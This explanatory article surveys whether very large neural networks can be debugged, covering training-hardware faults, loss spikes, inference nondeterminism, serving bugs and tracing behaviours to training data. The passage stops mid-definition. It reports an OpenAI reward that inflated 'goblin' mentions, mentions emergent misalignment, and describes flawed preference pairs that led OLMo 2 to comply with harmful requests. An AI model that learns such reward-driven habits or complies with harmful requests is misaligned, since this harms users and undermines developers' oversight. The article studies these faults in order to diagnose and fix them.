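# Whether very large neural networks can be debugged, and what it takes to trace their behaviour

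## What it means to debug a trained neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets from examples. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights or more. Debugging such a network, much like debugging any other program, means reproducing an unwanted behaviour, locating its cause, explaining it, repairing it and checking the repair. Tracing is the part of debugging that follows a behaviour back to its cause, either inside the network or in its training.

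Many people doubt that the largest neural networks can be debugged. The weaker claim is that tracing a large model takes a lot of computing power and explains only part of its behaviour. The stronger claim is that nobody can meaningfully debug such a model without enormous computing power, perhaps as much as training took.

The weak form is easy to find in the technical literature. *DebugLM* (2026), which proposes training models to tag their answers with the datasets behind them, describes model failures as hard to debug because developers cannot see where a behaviour came from and so patch it by trial and error. The strong form seems to have no standard statement, though several people have come close to making one. A blog post at inkdroid (2024) compared a language model with the file that runs the Python programming language. Both are unreadable blobs, but engineers can rebuild Python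 from its source and debug it when it misbehaves. According to the post, the same is not true of the model. Matt Welsh, a computer scientist, said in a 2023 talk for ACM, a professional society for computing, that nobody understands how large AI models work, which he called a "dirty secret".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that generative AI is opaque in a way ordinary software is not. As a result, he wrote, developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviours and struggle to rule them out. But he also bet strongly that researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, and he noted that much of the research doesn't need huge computing resources. His essay therefore doesn't support the stronger conclusion that very large neural networks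 can't be debugged.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, are more pessimistic. They think it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They are objecting to neuron-by-neuron explanations, however, and recommend working with patterns across many neurons instead. They also say little about computing power. Their example of the effort required is an analysis of one 70-billion-weight model that took researchers months.

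### How a transformer produces an output

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network first looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The network computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that token and each earlier one. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one. The network then weights each value by its share, sums them, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", attention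 can carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", the token just before the verb.

The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (for instance, one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. If x is the residual stream and f the nonlinear function, then, apart from some rescaling, a layer computes:

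x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + W₂ f(W₁x′)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same. An engineer with access to the model can print any of these numbers. For this reason Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science who replied to Welsh in Communications of the ACM, called deep learning a "white box". In her view, the difficulty is that people cannot force the numbers into familiar concepts.

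Training starts from random weights. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and the loss measures its error: L = −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats this over many batches of text. Later stages update the weights in the same way but use a different signal, such as example answers to imitate or scores for whole responses (rewards), and nothing in the procedure favours weights that a person could interpret.

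A typical language-model training run uses up to 1,000 machines, according to *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on faults in the communication between training machines. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the file containing an advanced model's weights is terabytes in size.

### Five steps, in a program and in a network

For ordinary software, Ko's *Debugging* distinguishes a failure, which is behaviour that breaks the program's requirements, from a defect, which is the code responsible. The defect produces a wrong internal state, such as a counter that holds 0 instead of 1, and that state leads to the failure. In a neural network, the failure clearly corresponds to a bad output and the wrong state to some pattern of activations. It is much less clear what corresponds to the defect, and most of the dispute over whether networks can be debugged is about that.

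A small example in Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* shows the five steps clearly. A program should sort the numbers it receives, but given 11 and 14 it prints 0 and 11. Zeller reproduces the failure by running the program again. To locate the cause, he forms and tests hypotheses, and finds that the sorting routine receives a list length of 3 instead of 2. He halts the program just before the sort, sets the length to 2 by hand and lets it continue, and the output is correct. He calls the resulting explanation a diagnosis, meaning a theory that accounts for the failure and predicts when it will disappear. He then repairs the program by changing one line and runs it again to check the fix.

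*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from IBM in which Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, a model with about 8 billion weights, did badly at filling in a missing middle section of computer code. To reproduce the failure, the researchers ran a standard test that executes the generated code. The model's first attempt passed on only 15% of single-line gaps, 6% of multi-line gaps and 1.5% of gaps cut at random places. The errors showed that the code was mostly correct but the indentation was wrong, and the researchers traced this to the training data. The training examples were split at logical boundaries in the code, so the middle sections rarely contained indentation. The researchers rebuilt the dataset with random splits and trained the model on it, and the three pass rates rose to 72%, 45% and 56%.

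That is a complete debugging cycle, carried out without inspecting the network's internals. It is a little less controlled than Zeller's, because he could change one number and hold everything else fixed. Here the low scores came from the finished instruct model and the high ones from its base version after training on the new data, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at the task and not from the corrected splits.

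Reproducing a failure is also different for a language model, because it draws its tokens at random. Its failure is usually a rate over many trials, whereas a program that sorts wrongly does so every time. Someone must also decide what counts as a failure. Ko points out that a defect exists only relative to requirements. For networks, the requirements are often missing. Shbita and colleagues had to build a test that defined a good diagram before they could debug a model that drew diagrams from descriptions. In another case, several models that answered questions from retrieved documents failed on the same part of a benchmark because the benchmark was at fault. After the team corrected the reference answers and the automatic judging, the measured correctness of one 70-billion-weight model rose from 0.71 to 0.87.

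The team also describes a crude but useful experiment for locating a cause, the "glass-ceiling test". A Granite model wrote correct database queries in the GraphQL language only about 20% of the time, and better prompts raised this to 27%. When the team added the test questions themselves to the training data, accuracy rose to 96%. They concluded that the obstacle was the model's lack of exposure to the language, not its design. A model can reach 96% partly by memorising questions it has already seen, so the figure is a poor guide to what training without the test questions would achieve. With proper training data, the team reached 60%.

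The two kinds of system differ most in how they are repaired. Zeller edits one line, which affects only the runs that use that line. In a network the same weights serve every behaviour, so retraining to fix one may damage another. Shbita and colleagues tested for such damage after the GraphQL work and found none on generic tasks. For both kinds of system, a successful fix does not show that there are no other defects. Zeller gives this warning about a program of a few dozen lines.

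### Three places where a fault can lie

The first is the machinery, the hardware and software that train a model and run it for users. A model with good weights can still produce nonsense if the program serving it has a bug. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, collected 929 real bugs from five widely used serving programs and sorted them into 28 root causes. These are ordinary software faults, but scale makes them harder to find. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) lists obstacles including the gap between symptom and cause and the large amount of computation needed to reproduce a bug. *Mycroft* adds that the volume of records is an obstacle, since detailed software traces can exceed 100 megabytes per processor for every training step.

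A fault can also be in the training signal, the data and rewards from which the network learned. In the case of the missing indentation, every machine worked correctly and the training process ran as its designers intended, but the examples led the network to learn the wrong thing.

On an O'Reilly podcast, Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described a fault in the learned computation itself. Claude activates a group of neurons by default when asked about a person, and these promote an "I don't know" answer. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates other neurons that represent a known person, and these switch the default off. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default stays on and the model declines to answer. When Ameisen's team forced the known-person neurons on for someone who was not famous, the model answered anyway. He reported that some spontaneous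 hallucinations (confident false statements) arise the same way, when the known-person neurons activate by mistake.

A single failure can have causes both inside the network and in its training. The known-person signal is a product of training, so a full account of the hallucination might include both the misfiring neurons and whatever in the data or rewards made them misfire. To suppress the signal during a run, an engineer needs to know which neurons are involved. Preventing the fault in the next model probably requires finding out what in training caused it.

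### What "opaque" can mean

The same distinction applies to opacity. A network has opacity of inference if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why a given input leads to a given output. It has opacity of training if they cannot explain how its weights came out of its training data. A system can have one kind without the other. A table of a billion word counts used to classify documents has only opacity of inference, because it is too large for anyone to take in even though any entry can be recomputed from the data. A network with two weights can have only opacity of training. A person can work out its output with a pencil, but if training adjusted those weights a million times on shuffled examples, it may be hopeless to try to identify which examples gave them their final values.

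The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, offers a finer division, into three kinds of knowledge that a system can permit or deny:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and particular data.

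Her example of a failure that only the last would reveal is cosmic rays flipping bits in the data stored on a telescope carried by a balloon. The algorithm and the code are both fine, so studying them would not turn up the error.

Neural networks do worst on functional transparency. Creel points out that a learning system involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. Engineers wrote the first and know it well. Given the weights and an input, they can also follow every neuron's response through a small network, which is a sort of structural knowledge. They still cannot say what procedure the network has learned or how much each neuron contributed. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) is stricter, holding that deep learning models have neither functional nor structural transparency. The disagreement seems mostly about whether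 following the arithmetic counts as understanding the structure.

Creel argues that the three kinds of transparency are independent and that one alone can be enough for a particular purpose. This is the more useful part of the argument for debugging, because an engineer who wants to know why a model gave one wrong answer needs to understand less than a scientist who wants to know the model's whole algorithm.

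### The strong claim as five premises

The strong claim rests on five premises. If the first two are true, programmers' usual shortcuts don't work and only the full record of the arithmetic is left. If the next two are true, that record is too long to read and takes too many resources to obtain. The fifth is that a partial record isn't enough. All five concern finding and explaining the cause of a failure. An engineer can still reproduce the failure, retrain the model and test it again without examining its internal computation.

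1. *A learned behaviour has no line of code to inspect.* Zeller calls program code the basis of almost all debugging techniques, because it is what all possible runs of a program have in common. When a video-game character speaks a line, Amodei observes, somebody programmed that line in. Nobody programmed in a chatbot's choice of words.

2. *The network's parts have no readable meaning.* Amodei reports that when his colleagues examined the neurons of language models, the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, an effect researchers call superposition. Hill doubts that there was ever reason to expect anything else. She asks why a network that recognises dogs should contain a part for "wet nose", merely because people would mention one.

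3. *A trace has too many steps for a person to follow.* Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations for every token. Someone checking one operation per second would need about 500 years to get through a single token. Creel makes the same objection to the idea that slowing a computation down would make it transparent: for a long enough program, the checking would outlast the checker.

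4. *Obtaining a trace costs computing power comparable to training.* The thought here is that finding the cause of a behaviour would mean repeating the training without the suspect data, or else training further networks, on a similar scale, to interpret the first.

5. *A partial trace is not enough.* Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any summary short enough to understand must drop the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks often lie in those cases. Creel gives a logical version of the point. Following one path from one input to one output does not make the whole system transparent, since the path might be an unusually easy one, such as an input that immediately triggers an error message.

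## Faults in the hardware and software that train and serve a model

A hardware or software fault occurs when a chip or a program does something its engineers did not intend. For example, a cable fails and training stops, or a chip multiplies two numbers wrongly. Unlike a learned behaviour, which has no line of code to inspect, the software here was written by people and can be read. The hard step is usually reproducing the fault. If it appeared on 16,000 processors, it may seem that only someone with that many could debug it.

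### Hardware failures

Companies train large models on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. The GPUs in a training job work in step, exchanging results before the weights change, so one failed chip can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion weights, records 466 stoppages over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. Maintenance and deliberate changes accounted for 47, and the other 419 were unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

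Even so, Meta's engineers had to do major manual work only three times. Automation handled the rest, and the job spent over 90% of its time on useful training. To diagnose hangs, the engineers used a recorder that logs every exchange between GPUs in a buffer of limited size. They switched on heavier tracing only when they needed it, without restarting the job. This helps limit the volume of logs, a problem that *Mycroft* raises.

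Some failures are hard to notice. *Mycroft* describes "gray failures", in which training halts with no obvious alert, for instance because one exchange between GPUs is stuck. Meta also had trouble with GPUs that still worked but ran slowly, because one slow GPU can delay thousands of others. Its tools ranked suspicious exchanges between GPUs, and checking the top few was usually enough to find the slow one.

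*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, compared with nearly eight unexpected ones a day for Llama 3 on half as many GPUs. Larger clusters will have more. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 44,000 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes.

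A small cluster won't fail that often. But an engineer normally has to find one broken part, and can repair it without understanding anything about the model.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is harder to debug. A defective chip returns a wrong result without raising an error, so the job continues with bad numbers. Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to this. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions (5.5%) came from numerical problems or silent corruption, and these often needed manual investigation. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. According to the paper, factory tests miss some defective chips because the heavy load of training can bring out defects that don't appear during screening.

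The training loss does not reliably reveal arithmetic errors caused by faulty hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the loss can stay similar to that of a fault-free run while the weights drift away from the values correct arithmetic would have produced.

Researchers can study the damage such faults do without a large cluster by inserting errors into a small training run. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with two models of roughly a billion weights or fewer. When the network was computing its output, errors in the queries and keys of attention did lasting harm, while errors elsewhere mattered less. When the training program was computing gradients, the location of an error mattered little, and the damage depended mostly on the gradients' exponents, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. Protection based on these findings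 slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) worked with models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Corruption sometimes caused a brief jump in the loss and sometimes permanently changed the weights. Their remedy is to watch for suspicious updates and recompute the latest training step when one appears. This takes little extra computation, but neither team tested its method on a model anywhere near the size of Llama 3.

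### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. Corruption can cause one, but spikes also occur when every chip is working properly. The best-known early case is the training of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that Google described in 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports that the PaLM team saw roughly 20 spikes. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

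The loss spike in PaLM's training came from a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model. When the PaLM team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the spike did not appear. Text that was harmful in itself should have caused trouble from either starting point. Similarly, some inputs crash an ordinary program only after it has been running for a while.

Later practice also suggests that the data in a batch that triggers a spike is not itself bad. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training a model with about 300 billion weights. When the training system detects a spike, it cancels the update and mixes the same data back into later batches at random. The paper reports that this reduces the harm from spikes.

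*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes replays of a spike in a model with 375 billion weights. The loss shot up from roughly 0.9 to 18 around step 199,555, and the engineers' system restarted training from a checkpoint saved at step 199,500. Six of the resumed attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. When the engineers went back further, to step 196,000, the new replay passed the same point without trouble. Assuming the replays used the same batches, the difference must have been in the weights or in the optimizer's state. (The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates, and it keeps running averages of past gradients.)

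The engineers had not found the underlying cause, though. Spikes returned a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch. The size of the gradient gave clear warning only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

These replays needed enough machines to train the full model, but only briefly. A replay from step 199,500 reaches the spike in about 50 steps, roughly a hundredth of one percent of the 450,000 steps in the model's initial training.

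Not every model of this size has the problem. Meta saw few spikes with Llama 3 and never had to intervene. The K2-Horizon team suspects it caused the problem by keeping the learning rate (the size of each update) at its peak for the whole run. Meta gradually lowered its learning rate, but the two runs differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the team's guess.

### Reproducing instabilities in small models

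Teams had often reported that large models became unstable during training under settings that worked for small ones. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced two of these instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023).

One occurs in attention. The scores from multiplying queries by keys grow so large that softmax gives nearly all the weight to a single token. Other researchers had met this in an image model with 22 billion weights and fixed it by rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them. The other concerns the logits, which drift towards very negative values. Wortsman and colleagues produced it in a model with only 2.4 million weights. The PaLM team's fix, called z-loss, adds a small penalty to the loss:

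L′ = L + λ (log Z)², where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the zⱼ are the logits and λ is a small constant (10⁻⁴ in these experiments). The penalty keeps log Z near zero, which stops the drift. Both fixes worked in the small models, as they had in the large ones.

Every run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had diverged, meaning that its loss rose and did not recover. The team fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained one, and it diverged. This is stronger evidence than reproducing a known fault, because the prediction could have been wrong.

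These experiments covered slow divergence, not sudden spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied spikes in models of 28 million to 1.4 billion weights, again with high learning rates. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's state only postponed the next one, which suggests that the PaLM remedy does not remove the underlying cause. A small change to the network worked much better. Each layer rescales its numbers to a standard size, and when training could adjust that scale, sudden spikes became much rarer in all five pairs of matched runs.

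Chen and colleagues also explain a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length, then deteriorates permanently. In their account, Adam, a common optimizer, gradually shifts the average of all the logits. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but many training runs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For example, given logits of 3 and 5, softmax assigns the second a probability of 0.88. Adding 1,000 to both should leave the probabilities unchanged, but near 1,000 the format can represent only multiples of 4. Both 1,003 and 1,005 become 1,004, and each token gets a probability of 0.5.

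The experiments support this explanation. Rounding error in the final matrix grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Lower precision made the runs fail sooner, and computing that one matrix in a 32-bit format kept them stable for as long as the team trained them. The team found and fixed the cause using models that a university group can afford to train.

A search like this can also succeed without a full explanation. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the developers could not trace the spikes to any piece of training data. They varied the design and settings one after another, and eventually prevented the spikes by moving the rescaling step within each layer and shortening the optimizer's memory.

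Whether the loss spikes in the largest runs have the same causes is still an open problem, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), which demonstrates a spike in a model with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product has to match a target. When η(w₁² + w₂²) is greater than 2, where η is the learning rate, each update overshoots the lowest point of the loss and lands higher on the opposite side. With η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the weights settle in a flatter region. Spikes in large runs might arise this way or through one of at least two other mechanisms.

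Some faults appear only at full scale. A small cluster won't have a failure every few hours, and it won't make a data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts, which Meta observed when all its GPUs paused or restarted together. A spike that depends on one checkpoint of a 375-billion-weight model can be reproduced only on machines that can run that checkpoint. The smaller K2-Horizon models would have been little help in studying such spikes, because four of the five needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, while the largest model needed 13.8 in its first phase. Silent corruption requires the defective chip and a heavy enough load, but not necessarily the rest of the cluster.

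### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Debugging is easier when the same input always gives the same result. A language model's results often vary even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token and the output should therefore be repeatable.

The underlying reason is rounding. A forum post titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this example:

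(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. If it keeps about 16 digits of each number, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ leaves it unchanged. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first. A language model adds up long lists of numbers, and a different order can change the last digits of a logit. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so two runs of the same prompt may then produce answers with little in common.

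Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that the order of additions varies mostly because the batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together, varies (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025). The GPU's programs divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. The researchers argued that this is mostly wrong, because the computation that produces a token usually contains no addition whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

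They fixed this by rewriting the programs to add in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post from a company that sells a code-editing model, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change and only one after it, with about 34% overhead. That may be too much for a public service, but an engineer could accept it while trying to reproduce one bad answer.

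Training can also be made deterministic. The 100,000-GPU paper describes a setup in which each step sees the same data on every run and each operation always gives the same output for the same input. Two healthy runs should then match exactly, so a mismatch points to a bug or a defective chip. Without determinism, tiny rounding differences can make two replays diverge. Such differences might be why one of the six K2-Horizon attempts got past the spike.

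### Three bugs in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs that overlapped in time, all in the systems that run the models rather than in the weights.

The first bug began on 5 August. It sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how traffic was shared between servers increased the number of misdirected requests, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% went to the wrong servers. A user who had reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people repeatedly got worse answers while others noticed nothing.

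The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. To avoid nonsense, the program considers only the most probable tokens, those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Finding them means sorting numbers spread across many chips. A fast approximate method for this sometimes returned completely wrong results, and could drop the most probable token from the list.

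Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the answer right. The scores were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random decline. When they rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. (Faults in what a model has learned can escape measurement too: no training metric showed the fondness for goblins that OpenAI later investigated in its models.)

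Anthropic says users' examples of odd behaviour helped it isolate the bugs. Engineers traced the stray characters, a distinctive symptom, to the faulty setting, which they reversed on 2 September. They corrected the routing of requests two days later.

The third bug took more work because an earlier workaround had been hiding it. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. They later found a cause. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. The August code fixed that mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method. This second fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

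A short piece of code settled the matter by reproducing the fault in the approximate method without running any of Anthropic's models, which are spread over tens of chips or more. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which pointed to the software that translates programs for TPUs. The engineers switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

Anthropic investigated extensively but could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. It reversed the change on that model as a precaution, without confirming that the bug affected it.

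## Tracing a behaviour to the training data and rewards

The three Claude bugs were in software that people had written. When that software works and a model still misbehaves, the cause is probably in the model's training. Tracing a behaviour to training means working out whether the behaviour would have appeared without a particular example or reward.

The exact way to find out is to train the model again without the example, which statisticians call leave-one-out retraining. Let f measure the behaviour, for instance as the probability of a certain answer. If w is the set of weights from normal training and w₋z the set from training without example z, then:

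effect of z = f(w) − f(w₋z)

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring the effect of each training example by retraining without it takes a separate run for every example, which is infeasible for a large model. Rewards present the same problem, since removing one means repeating the part of training that used it.

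Retraining once per example might not even be enough, because the random starting weights and the shuffled order of the data also affect the result. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-weight model across runs that differed only by chance. Leaving out one passage probably changes the loss by much less. Detecting its effect would require training many models with the passage and many without it, then comparing the averages.

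Engineers therefore usually find a suspected cause using methods that take less computation than retraining, and retrain, if at all, only to test it. The IBM team did this with the missing indentation, where the suspected cause was a whole dataset.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how the company traced an odd habit in its public models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

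A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the model had simply picked up a trend from the internet.

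Mentions of the creatures seemed to grow from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that the Nerdy instructions were only part of the explanation and that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, also contributed. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

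Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely turned up in tasks where scores were high anyway. However, answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those. An easy way to separate the effect of the word from that of the other playfulness would be to replace only the word "goblin" with a duller one and score the answer again. OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

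The reward also applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked the habit during training, both with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so if one doubled, the other roughly doubled too, though from a different starting level. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. (Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely, is a more worrying case of such spread.)

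OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made the spread worse. The reward favoured a playful style, some of the playful answers contained goblins, and OpenAI reused answers written by its models as examples for later models to imitate. When it searched the examples prepared for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

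OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a public Nerdy personality, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them, which addresses the behaviour but not its cause.

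The concentration in Nerdy responses, the higher scores and the parallel rise together make OpenAI's explanation convincing, but this main evidence is correlational, because none of it came from changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the Nerdy personality was gone, which shows that its instructions had been drawing out the habit, but not that the reward had created it. OpenAI does not describe inspecting the model's internal activations or retraining it without the reward. It also gives no figures for a model trained after the repair, which would be the best test.

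Still, the investigation is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. OpenAI found a plausible cause of a production model's behaviour by counting words and comparing scores. It needed its own logs, rewards and training data, which outsiders don't have, but apparently far less computing power than a training run.

### Testing a suspect by repeating one stage

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tested the training data they suspected by retraining the model without it. They studied OLMo 2, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. A late stage of its training, called direct preference optimization (DPO), uses prompts that each have one accepted and one rejected answer, and adjusts the weights to favour the accepted one. After this stage, the 7-billion-weight version sometimes complied with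 harmful requests it had previously refused.

The fault was accidental. An automatic process had built the 378,341 pairs by collecting answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade them. In some pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request that the rejected answer refused.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri ran both answers in each pair through the checkpoint from before the DPO stage. They averaged the residual stream over each answer's tokens at one layer and subtracted the rejected answer's average from the accepted one's. The resulting vector, d, estimates the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They made a similar vector, b, for the unwanted behaviour by subtracting the old refusals from the new harmful answers. They then scored each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two:

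score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

A score of 1 means the pair pushes the model exactly towards the bad behaviour, and a score of 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

The researchers then changed 30,000 high-ranking pairs and repeated the DPO stage from the same checkpoint. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, though some harmful answers remained.

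Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and cost about $30. LESS, a method based on gradients, took 128 hours and cost $320, and using a language model to judge every pair cost $500, but both worked less well. Retraining cost extra. Each test meant repeating the whole DPO stage, so Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour thoroughly, but they never had to repeat pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

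The researchers also hadn't known about the fault beforehand. They took random samples of 350 user prompts and 350 training pairs, scored every combination of prompt and training pair, and grouped those with similar scores. One group showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, and another showed that it had learned to give longer replies to greetings. A third contained the harmful answers. A search like this can find faults nobody thought to test for, but only if those faults affect the prompts in the sample.

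### Influence functions

If the suspect could be anywhere in the pretraining data, repeating one late stage won't help. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining without doing any. The influence of a training example z on a behaviour f is:

I(z) = −∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

The terms are:

- w is the list of trained weights.
- ∇L(z, w) is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the direction in weight space that makes the model worse at predicting z. The minus sign reverses it.
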